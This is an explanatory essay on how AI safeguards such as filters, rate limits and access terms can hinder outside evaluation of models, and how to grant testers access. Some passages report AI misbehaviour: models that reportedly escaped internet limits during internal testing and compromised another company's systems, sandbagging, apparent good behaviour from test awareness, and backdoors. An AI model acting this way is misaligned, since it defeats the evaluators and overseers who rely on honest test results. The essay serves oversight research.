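# When safeguards against AI weaken the oversight of AI, and how to design them so they do not

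## What oversight of AI depends on and how a safeguard can weaken it

Oversight of AI means checking what an AI system can do, what it does in practice, and whether its safeguards work. People inside and outside the company that built the system do this checking. They all need evidence, which they get through what can be called oversight channels, such as access to the model, test results, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, data from online platforms, and archived web pages.

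A safeguard is any restriction that a company, government or website adopts to prevent harm from AI or misuse of it. Examples include filters on dangerous questions, limits on who may use a model, and blocks on programs that copy web pages. These restrictions can weaken oversight because people who check AI systems often do the same things as people who misuse them. A security researcher who wants to know whether a model will help with a break-in has to ask it for that help, so a restriction that stops someone planning a break-in will usually stop the researcher too.

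### Who checks, and what they need to see

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes how much access different groups usually have to an AI system. Company staff have the most, with white-box access that lets them examine and alter the model's inner workings and inspect the data and training that produced it. Auditors the company trusts tend to get grey-box access, which means some internal documents and some tests under controlled conditions. Regulators get grey-box or white-box access. Academics, campaign groups and ordinary users have black-box access, which means they can only enter inputs and read the outputs.

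Deeper access is not better for every purpose. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that outside researchers and users often run into behaviour that never turns up in a controlled test. But black-box testing of a finished product through its public interface reveals little about the risks from what a company does with its models before releasing them, or with models it never releases. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's models, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

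Government institutes have had much more access than most other outside testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test models before release, and a few of their projects have included access to a model's written reasoning or a company's internal documents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public.

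Outside assessors have begun to get more access to AI companies. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first "embedded" assessment, in which outsiders get something close to an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the deal and the choice of assessors, but judged that it fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI signed the agreements voluntarily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes it as a problem that independent evaluation still depends on the goodwill of a handful of companies.

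Journalists mostly need an ordinary account and permission to test the system with requests it should refuse. When the social media company X announced new curbs on its chatbot Grok, nine reporters tried them out. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok sometimes still produced sexualized images of people, even after the reporters had warned it that those people did not consent.

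Archivists keep records that other people use to check claims. The best-known archive is the Wayback Machine, which has stored copies of web pages since 1996. Its operator, the Internet Archive, counts more than 100 news articles a month that cite or rely on those copies. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the archived page is often the only reliable record of the original version of a news story that was later edited or taken down. Most of this has nothing to do with AI, but a reporter who suspects that an AI company has quietly reworded a safety promise needs a record of the old wording.

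### How the common restrictions work

A misuse filter is an automated classifier, usually a smaller AI system running alongside the main one, that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. It sometimes misses harmful requests and sometimes blocks legitimate ones, which are called false positives. Developers accept some false positives on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 to catch many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. When a filter blocks a request, sometimes the user gets a refusal, and sometimes the system uses a fallback, passing the request to a different, usually weaker model that answers instead.

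Websites have their own tools for controlling access by programs. A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies them. Search engines, archives and AI companies all run crawlers. A website can publish a file named robots.txt that tells named crawlers which pages they may visit, but it works only if the crawlers' operators choose to respect it. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle or background check meant to let people through and keep programs out. A data interface, often called an API, lets programs request data or model answers from a service. Researchers use these interfaces to collect thousands of posts or run thousands of test questions, which nobody could do by hand. The owner can close an interface, charge for it or limit its use.

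Then there are restrictions made only of words, chiefly the terms of use that every account holder accepts.

### Four kinds of damage

A safeguard weakens oversight most plainly when it keeps testers from examining a model. Sometimes testers can get access, but only on terms they cannot accept. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, keeps some questions secret so that no developer can train a model on them. It declined to run those questions on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored them for 30 days.

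Distortion is harder to spot because the tester can still run the test and get a result, but the result doesn't measure what it is supposed to. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that some published scores for Claude Fable 5 included answers from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 because filters had diverted some of the questions to that model. Testers could at least find those diversions in the logs. Anthropic had also limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models, and users at first could not see when those limits were active. After the launch, the company switched to a visible fallback, according to an announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Hidden limits are the worst case for testers because they have no reason to doubt the result.

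Rules can deter testing without any technical barrier, because a tester who could run a test may fear a ban or a lawsuit. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Terms of use barred deliberate attempts to break a model's protections, which safety testing depends on, and companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that even careful researchers must keep rereading the terms, since a change can force a project in a new direction. The Stanford brief proposes a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testing in good faith.

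Deterrence is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can count the studies that were never run. Occasionally a footnote or an ethics statement mentions tests that researchers decided not to run. For *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a study of how people and programs attack AI models to find their faults, the researchers asked several companies for permission to test their closed models. They received no reply and did not test those models.

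The last kind is loss of record, where the evidence no longer exists. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today* (Lozo, 2026) describes major publishers blocking the Wayback Machine to keep their articles out of AI training. A company can reverse an exclusion and let a tester run the test a few months late, but once a page has changed, nobody can go back and archive the earlier version.

One restriction can do several of these things at once. A filter may refuse some of a tester's questions, divert others to a weaker model, and flag the account in a way that discourages the tester from continuing.

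### Why a safeguard can hide its own faults

All this matters more because developers can only partly tell for themselves whether their safeguards work. They run their own tests and watch for misuse, but they also rely on outsiders, and say so. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, several private organisations and the company's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Claude Fable 5's protections before its release.

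They did not find everything. Within days of the launch on 9 June 2026, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the filters and got the model to point out software weaknesses. The gap was small, since Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and outside testers at CAISI tested both the old protections and the new. Brundage and colleagues describe earlier cases in which the British and American institutes tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed.

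Now suppose the safeguard itself keeps such people away. The number of faults that a developer hears about from outside is roughly the number that exist multiplied by the chance that somebody finds and reports each one:

reported faults ≈ existing faults × chance of discovery and report

Suppose a filter has 20 faults and outside testers have an even chance of catching each, so the developer receives about 10 reports. The developer then tightens its account rules, many testers drop out, and the chance of catching each fault falls to one in ten. Reports fall by 80%, to about 2, although the filter still has all 20 faults. A safeguard that stops testing also stops reports of its own failures, so anyone who judges the filter by the number of complaints will conclude that it improved, and may well use the same account rules next time.

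In a milder case, good testing led to a safeguard that makes further testing harder, though no one did anything wrong. Claude Fable 5 has a new filter because outsiders tested the old one, and the new filter blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The circularity argument assumes that somebody acts on what outsiders find, but there is little public evidence of this. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Stephen Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) reviewed 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 had no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. If developers mostly ignore outside findings, losing those findings does less harm than the argument suggests.

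This point has two limits. First, the study counted a response only if the company publicly tied it to the finding, so it left out quiet repairs. Second, developers are not the only ones who need the findings. Governments decide what to permit, and customers decide what to buy, partly based on whether the protections work, and neither can run the developer's internal tests. The argument is strongest where a developer is actively adjusting a safeguard in response to reports, as with the Fable 5 filter, and weaker where nobody listens to reports, because the problem there is something other than access.

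### What counts as a case

Complaints about lost access are easy to make, and some of them have little to do with AI safeguards. Three conditions separate the relevant cases from the rest:

1. Someone adopted the restriction at least partly against AI or its misuse.
2. A checker lost something specific, such as a test result, a data feed or a set of archived pages.
3. Someone relied on what was lost.

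The ARC Prize case meets all three conditions. Anthropic introduced the 30-day storage rule to study attempts to get around its protections, the foundation gave up a particular set of tests, and people who compare models by their ARC scores went without a score.

Other cases do not meet the conditions, including some that plainly hurt oversight. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. This constrains checking, but it does not meet the first condition because its purpose is to protect trade secrets, not to prevent misuse of AI. A better-designed safeguard would therefore not help.

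A dispute over British testing is a borderline case of a safeguard weakening oversight. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute until US authorities had tested them. The institute stood to lose its testing before release. It is less clear whether the request was meant as a safeguard. Washington's wish to review the models first suggests caution, but the reason a senior official gave was that "they're American companies", according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October.

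Mixed motives like these are normal. Publishers who block archives cite scraping by AI companies, and EFF points out that several of them, including the New York Times, are also suing AI companies over copyright. The first condition includes the words "at least partly" because requiring a pure motive would exclude almost every case. The mix of motives still affects which remedies would work. A publisher worried only about AI training might accept an archive that keeps AI companies out, but one that wants to control every copy of its articles will not.

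A restriction that meets the three conditions is not necessarily a mistake. The storage rule that kept ARC's questions away also helps Anthropic catch people who break its protections, and the company might reasonably accept a missing score in return. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that scrutiny, security and efficiency conflict to some degree. It also finds that secure arrangements for outside testing could reduce the conflict considerably, and that companies have put into practice less than is already possible. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* (2026), a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, grants that there are reasonable arguments for giving vetted experts more access than everyone else. It objects that companies and governments now decide who gets that access case by case, often on criteria that no outsider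 can read, and with no clear way for those refused to appeal.

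## Deciding what access outside testers must keep

A developer can avoid much of this case-by-case bargaining by writing a list before it restricts access to a model. For each claim about the model that outsiders must be able to check, the list gives the access they need and whether anything else would work if the developer cannot grant it. The list should come first because engineers can easily include an off switch for testers while building a filter, but adding one after the filter runs through the whole product may be much harder.

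### One list, worked through

A hypothetical company with a new model plans to screen requests and answers with misuse filters, limit each account to 1,000 requests a day and keep the model's weights secret. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. The company wants customers and governments to believe six things.

| Claim | Access needed to check it | Possible substitute |
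|---|---|---|
| The model cannot give serious help with making a biological weapon | A "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse, with the filters off | Nothing as good; the company's complete test records come closest |
| The filters stop nearly all dangerous requests | A switch for the filters, and the filter's verdict on each request | Tests by a government institute, with a public summary |
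| Fewer than one in 10,000 answers to ordinary requests contain dangerous instructions | A much higher request limit | The probabilities the model gives to each word, which take fewer requests |
| The model does not hide its abilities during tests | Its written reasoning, permission to train it further, and ideally a view of its inner workings | No full substitute |
| Customers get the model that testers examined | A fixed version, and notice of every change | A cryptographic proof, once that is practical |
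| Thieves could not easily take the weights | Security documents, staff interviews and site visits | A confidential report by a security auditor |

If a tester with an ordinary account asks about pathogens and gets a refusal, the tester learns that the safeguards worked on that question, but not what the model would have answered if someone had got past them. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, argues that evaluators need to see both the model's abilities without safeguards and the risk that remains with them on.

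The third line comes down to arithmetic. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in 10,000, a tester who sends the permitted 1,000 requests in a day has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. Five days of testing raise that to 39%, and twenty days to 86%. Reaching 95% takes about 30,000 requests, or a month at the public limit. The company could raise the limit to 30,000 a day for a few named testers, who could then send that many in a day, and keep the ordinary limit for everyone else, including anyone trying to copy the model by collecting its answers.

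Word probabilities offer a shortcut. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A tester who can see these numbers can take one particular dangerous answer and multiply through it:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This gives the chance of that answer without sampling until it appears. But it covers only that exact wording, and the same instructions could be worded in thousands of ways, so testers still need to sample, though less.

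Nothing on the list requires the company to give anyone a copy of the weights. The fourth item comes closest, but the company can allow that testing on its own machines.

### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) provides a vocabulary for the middle column. It separates model access, information and time, which people tend to group together as "access". Model access is what testers can do with the model itself. Information is what the company tells them about the training data, the set-up customers will use, its own test results and its safeguards. The paper combines all three into access levels AL1 to AL3, and each level includes everything in the one before.

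| Level | What testers get | What it can reveal | Security risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, with written reasoning, a helpful-only version and a switch for the filters; basic facts about training data; a description of the safeguards; at least 20 business days | Obvious dangerous abilities and ways past the safeguards | A dishonest tester could use the unguarded version to do harm |
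| AL2 | Further training on the testers' own data; control over how the model picks its words; word probabilities; filter verdicts; a detailed account of the company's test methods | Abilities that only further training brings out; more exact estimates; weak spots in the filters | Probabilities can give away the model's size and design; leaked records of successful attacks would help attackers |
| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations and of the filters; a detailed breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; more than 20 business days | Behaviour that never shows in the answers; errors in the company's own reports | Testers could reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights; leaked filter settings would help attackers |

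Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for a release with a large jump in ability. They would reserve AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the test results.

AL1 gives evaluators considerably more than public access does, though both are black-box. Ordinary customers cannot switch off the filters or query a version of the model that was never trained to refuse. Most evaluators had only public access at the end of 2025, so they were working below the lowest level on this scale.

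The labels also mean different things in different papers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three levels four months later but put a model's raw written reasoning and its system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model before any user types) at AL2. Charnock and colleagues put both at AL1. Brundage and colleagues count written reasoning as grey-box access. A contract that promises "AL1 access" could therefore leave the two sides with different ideas of what a tester may see, so it is safer to name each function.

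More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Seeing word probabilities can make up for some lost time, because testers then need fewer samples. But long documentation is little help to testers who have only three days to read it and run their tests. Documentation also cannot reveal a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) if the company does not know it is there.

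### What testers miss from the outside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box tests. One reason is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones they think to try. Backdoors are the extreme example. If the trigger is five random words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ combinations, too many for a tester to find the right one by guessing.

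Testers who see only inputs and outputs may also misidentify which feature of a question produced the answer, because they don't know how the model was built, according to Hurel and colleagues' summary of the 2024 paper. Suppose a model refuses a question about explosives when it is asked in French but answers it in English. The tester might report a weakness in English, when the company had installed a stricter filter for French.

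Failure is the hardest result to interpret, because a model that does badly on a dangerous task may lack the ability, may have been trained to refuse, or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. These causes can look the same from outside. A helpful-only version of the model removes the trained refusals. Further training on similar tasks can bring out an ability the model was not showing, and the model's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it is underperforming on purpose.

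METR had this problem when it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. It reported that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that it had too little information to interpret some results properly. Uuk cites the case in support of access to weights and infrastructure, but adds that METR could not have caught deliberate underperformance without the model's internal reasoning. If that means the model's written reasoning, a developer can show it to testers without giving them access to the weights. The case is better evidence for AL1 access supplemented with information such as written reasoning than for AL3.

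The evidence for AL3 comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which researchers altered a model's internal state or weights and found harmful behaviour that questioning the model had missed entirely. They report that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The embedded assessments that began in March have since let outsiders see more of what staff can see. It is reasonable to expect the methods to work on closed models too, but that is still an extrapolation. Casper is also an author of the Charnock and Brundage papers, so the three papers should not count as independent support for deeper access.

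### When the access does not work

Testers can have the right access on paper and still fail to get a usable result. Brundage and colleagues list practical obstacles, including "crushingly low rate limits". Very large, slow models time out. Some faults in the data interface appear only hours into a test. Without warning, a company introduces a new setting for how long the model reasons, which breaks an assumption built into the testers' software.

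The worst problems arise when the model changes during testing. Companies sometimes update a model halfway through a test, which invalidates the earlier results. When their servers are overloaded, some swap in a weaker model or a quantised one, which is a copy with its numbers rounded to save computing power. Companies do not always tell testers about these changes, and testers have few ways of finding out. In a test that lasts several days, they may therefore average results from two models without knowing it.

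Most of these are ordinary engineering faults rather than safeguards, but they determine whether the access on the list is useful. They are also easy to fix compared with anything at AL3. Without exposing any trade secrets, a company can freeze one version for the length of the test, record which model gave each answer, raise the limits for the testers' accounts and name an engineer to answer their messages.

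Time is harder to give because longer testing can delay the release. In 2025, the British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies whether models deceive people, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it. Charnock and colleagues compare this with the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. They argue that in one to three weeks, testers can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests, fix the ones that break or run anything a second time.

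The results for Sonnet 4.5 show why that matters. The model had low rates of deception in the tests, but Apollo was concerned that it may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Charnock and colleagues say that full internal reports and test transcripts could help testers tell whether good behaviour is real or a result of test awareness. Reading them also takes time, and the testers had only days.

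If a longer window lets testing start a month before release, the company will probably keep changing the model, and the testers may end up with results for a version that nobody ever uses. Testers should probably do the slow work on an early version and then repeat the most important tests on the final one. This requires the company to leave the final version unchanged for at least a few days.

### What developers stand to lose

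Companies have serious reasons to limit all this. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, consulted 39 experts and sorted the security risks of outside testing into seven groups:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities from what testers can see
- tampering with the model
- discovery of ways past its safeguards
- accidental exposure of secrets
- stolen login details
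- access that continues after it should have ended

Some of these leaks are indirect. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that word probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. At each step, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, from a much shorter list of internal numbers, perhaps 8,000 long. However many sets of scores an attacker collects, they can vary in only 8,000 independent ways. The attacker can use linear algebra to recover that number, which is the rank of the matrix of scores. It gives a competitor the model's width, which the company may have wanted to keep secret, but the competitor is still far from having the weights.

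Filter weaknesses are more worrying, because a tester who sees the filter's verdict on every request will learn exactly which attacks get through. The test is meant to find those attacks, but anyone who stole the tester's notes could use them to get past the filter. A helpful-only model is itself dangerous if the wrong person uses it. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

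Staff time may be what delays many arrangements, even though it sounds like a weaker objection. The developer's staff have to build the testers' accounts, vet people, black out documents and answer questions, often in the weeks before a launch, when the same engineers are busiest. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from a body whose members are leading developers, presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work "where appropriate". On that view, the company decides when outside assessment is appropriate, so the list should settle this in advance.

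### Opening a model without giving it away

There are ways to reduce these risks, and they differ a lot in how ready they are.

A **controlled interface** keeps the weights on the company's servers. The tester logs in, requests a permitted operation, such as further training on a set of examples, and gets back the result. The company gives each account only the functions its test needs, records what the tester does and sets an expiry date for the account. It can also limit how many word probabilities it returns, which makes the rank calculation harder. Companies can do this now. OpenAI has at various times offered word probabilities and further training on customers' own data, and both it and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes filter scores and details of how their filters are built. The work required is mainly engineering and supervision.

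Recording what testers do is itself a problem, because a company that can watch a test can also learn the questions. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the developer can neither observe nor influence the work. They also note that companies often refuse to promise not to train on the test data. A company can partly address this concern by recording which functions a tester used without keeping the questions. This makes a dishonest tester somewhat harder to catch, so it suits testers the company has already vetted.

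In an **on-site review**, testers come to the company's premises, or use a monitored laptop that it supplies, and read documents or run tests under supervision. They keep only their conclusions and approved notes. Businesses routinely do this in mergers, where a "clean team" sees the other side's confidential papers and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. The method needs no new technology and suits security documents and interviews. It requires travel, a room and an employee's time, and it favours testers who can spend weeks near the company's offices.

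A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents stay hidden even from the machine's owner. The company loads its model and the testers load their questions. The hardware then issues a signed statement of which program is running, so both sides can confirm it is the one they agreed on. The program runs the test and releases only the agreed results, so the testers never see the model's weights and the company never sees the questions. In principle, this would answer the ARC Prize Foundation's objection to Anthropic's storage rule.

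Enclaves are still at the pilot stage. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial with Anthropic and the British institute that used software from the non-profit OpenMined and Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in real use. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Enclaves also seem better suited to a fixed set of questions than to open exploration, because the two sides must agree beforehand on what information may leave the enclave.

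**Zero-knowledge proofs.** These let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The company first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint *C* that fits only one set of weights. It then answers a test question *x* with *y* and supplies a proof of this statement:

there are weights *W* with fingerprint *C*, and running *W* on *x* gives *y*

The tester checks the proof without seeing *W*. If the company later proves that its public product uses weights with the same fingerprint, customers know they are getting the model that the testers examined. That would settle the fifth line of the list but wouldn't help with the first, because even a perfect proof that a model refused a question is no evidence of what it can do. Researchers have proposed similar proofs about training data. Charnock and colleagues judge that privacy tools of this kind must become more efficient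 on large computations and easier to run before anyone can rely on them at scale.

For most of the invented company's list, then, ordinary methods are the useful ones. Charnock and colleagues believe that leading developers could already offer AL2 with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures. They argue largely from practice in other industries, and the comparison has limits. A bank does not risk its whole business by showing its books to an auditor, but a developer whose weights leak permanently loses control of its product. The comparison therefore holds well for AL2, where the weights stay where they are, but less well for AL3. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) also favours substantial access to model internals, but only behind several layers of defence against insiders, cyberattacks and weak procedures. It points out that AI has no equivalent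 of the nuclear industry's recognised international guidelines.

Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of whole audits, with what they call very high uncertainty. They use a separate scale of four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rates how far people can trust an audit's conclusions. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. It relies heavily on the company's own statements, and it can miss abilities that take skill to bring out and anything the company chooses to hide. An AAL-2 audit takes months, relies mainly on direct evidence, checks that the tested model is the one in use, and might cost $1 million or more. The top two levels need continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as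 a minimum for all leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead.

### What the European rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. The chapter calls for "appropriate" outside access but doesn't define exactly what that is. According to Charnock and colleagues, a company can meet this requirement through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which they match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They warn that following best practice will not always be enough to comply.

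Charnock and colleagues may understate the minimum. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix and gives examples of adequate access, including access to a model's activations (the internal values it computes while answering) and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust it). Charnock and colleagues put full access to both at AL3. Because these are only examples, a company need not provide them every time, but one that never lets testers do more than ask the model questions and read its answers has a weak case that its access is adequate. The appendix also lets a company skip outside evaluation if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if the company cannot find suitable evaluators after a reasonable effort.

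The Code is more concrete about models already on sale. Measure 3.5, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not train on the test questions or answers without permission, which addresses one of the complaints that Brundage and colleagues collected. The same exception for similarly safe models applies, and companies may set stricter criteria and security for the version with the fewest safeguards.

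The European Commission could demand access to models from 2 August 2026, under the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may ask for source code, weights, the computers that host the model and everything a company's own employees can reach. It may set minimum speeds and request volumes, and a company must not leave technical obstacles that materially impede the evaluation. It can also make the company switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. A company that fails to provide access can be fined under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*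 page. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports.

This addresses many of the practical obstacles, at least on paper. The article on access sets no rule for how long an evaluation should last, and it does not expressly mention versions without safeguards, though employee-level access would presumably include them. Uuk had asked for both while the regulation was in draft. The larger limit is that these rights belong only to the Commission and the experts it appoints, so a university laboratory or a newsroom gains nothing from them.

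### What testers ask for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones. Testers need enough technical access for the question at hand, which means at least being able to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally being able to see its internals. They also need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over what they test, how they test it and how they present the results. Charnock and colleagues add that AEF-1 recommends letting testers see system prompts, facts about training, earlier internal results and known weaknesses where relevant, and letting them train the model further if customers can.

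"Enough" for the question at hand is vague in much the same way as "appropriate". But it rightly makes the access depend on the claim, as the invented company's list does. A standard set of terms should also save the two sides some negotiating.

Version 1 of AEF-1 dates from December 2025. In late 2026 researchers were using it as a reference standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* cites it. Adan and colleagues built part of their framework on it, but they object that it assesses individual evaluations and so assumes that the tester already has access. They instead studied who gets access, in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents led by Britain and Singapore, Kenya's institute wrote new tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated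 test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running any of the models itself.

Across the cases, groups that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access behind them had at most partial independence. The sample is small and rests on published documents, but the pattern makes sense because whoever controls these resources can withdraw them. For this reason, Adan and colleagues count free credits from a developer as only partly under the tester's control. If the invented company gives a laboratory free use of its model, the agreement should state how long the access lasts and on what grounds the company may end it. It should not allow the company to end access because of an unwelcome finding.

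## Setting misuse filters without blocking safety and security research

Most people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer, so they use ordinary accounts and are subject to the same misuse filter as every other customer. Because their requests look like attacks, the filter is likely to block them far more often than it blocks other customers. A developer that tracks only the average block rate will not notice this difference.

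Training can make a model refuse some requests even without a filter. A refusal and a filter's block can look alike to the user, but they are fixed differently. A developer can replace a filter without changing the model, while changing what the model refuses usually takes more training. The best measurements so far are of refusals by models, but security researchers' complaints in 2026 were mostly about filters.

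### How a filter scores a request

A filter reads the request, and often the surrounding conversation and the model's answer. It scores how likely the content is to be something the developer has forbidden, and blocks everything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how a "persistence mechanism" works. Persistence is malicious software's ability to survive a restart. Either someone cleaning an infected computer or someone writing the malware could ask this. Suppose the filter scores the question at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.8, both people get an answer, and with a threshold of 0.5, neither does. No threshold can separate them, because the filter gives the same words the same score.

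Lowering the threshold catches more attacks and blocks more legitimate requests. Where it should sit depends on what each mistake costs. If *p* is the chance that a request is malicious, blocking makes sense when

*p* × cost of a missed attack > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive

If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless request, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The ratio could be far higher for help with a biological weapon, in which case it may make sense to block almost everything on the subject.

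Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic worked to improve its classifier, which is trained from a set of written rules that the company calls a constitution. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, prepared new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The company still keeps a "safety margin" by blocking requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

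A third way to cut false positives is to forbid less. If a developer lifts a ban on looking for software weaknesses, the classifier will block fewer requests even if it is no more accurate than before.

### Why the average hides the testers

Suppose a model receives a million requests in a day, and its filter treats three groups of users as follows.

| Who sends the requests | Requests | Share blocked | Number blocked |
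|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious users | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Safety and security testers | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Everyone else | 998,900 | 0.5% | about 4,995 |

The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that the filter blocks:

(600 + 4,995) ÷ 999,900 ≈ 0.56%

The company could truthfully publish that figure while its filter stopped most of the testing. The figure would be 0.50% if the filter blocked none of the testers' requests, and only 0.60% if it blocked all of them.

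Only 95 of the roughly 5,690 blocked requests are malicious, or about one in 60. The share is this low mostly because attacks are rare. With nearly a million harmless requests, even a small error rate produces far more mistaken blocks than there are malicious requests.

Excluding ordinary users, the filter has blocked 95 malicious requests and 600 from testers. A blocked request from these two groups has about a 14% chance of being malicious, far above the 0.1% at which blocking starts to make sense. So if the filter can use only the text, the developer is right to block the request. Raising the threshold would not help testers much, because a threshold high enough to let most of them through would also let most of the attackers through. Information that the text does not contain, such as a verified identity, would help. If only one in 100,000 requests from verified testers is malicious,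 then by the same calculation the developer is right to let them through.

A safeguard that affects little traffic overall can still heavily affect a few organisations. Anthropic's limits on help with developing advanced AI models, which were hidden at first and later made visible, are an example. In a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the day after Claude Fable 5's launch, the company estimated that these limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limits would have affected around 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were heavy users, but nobody could tell from the average whether they were.

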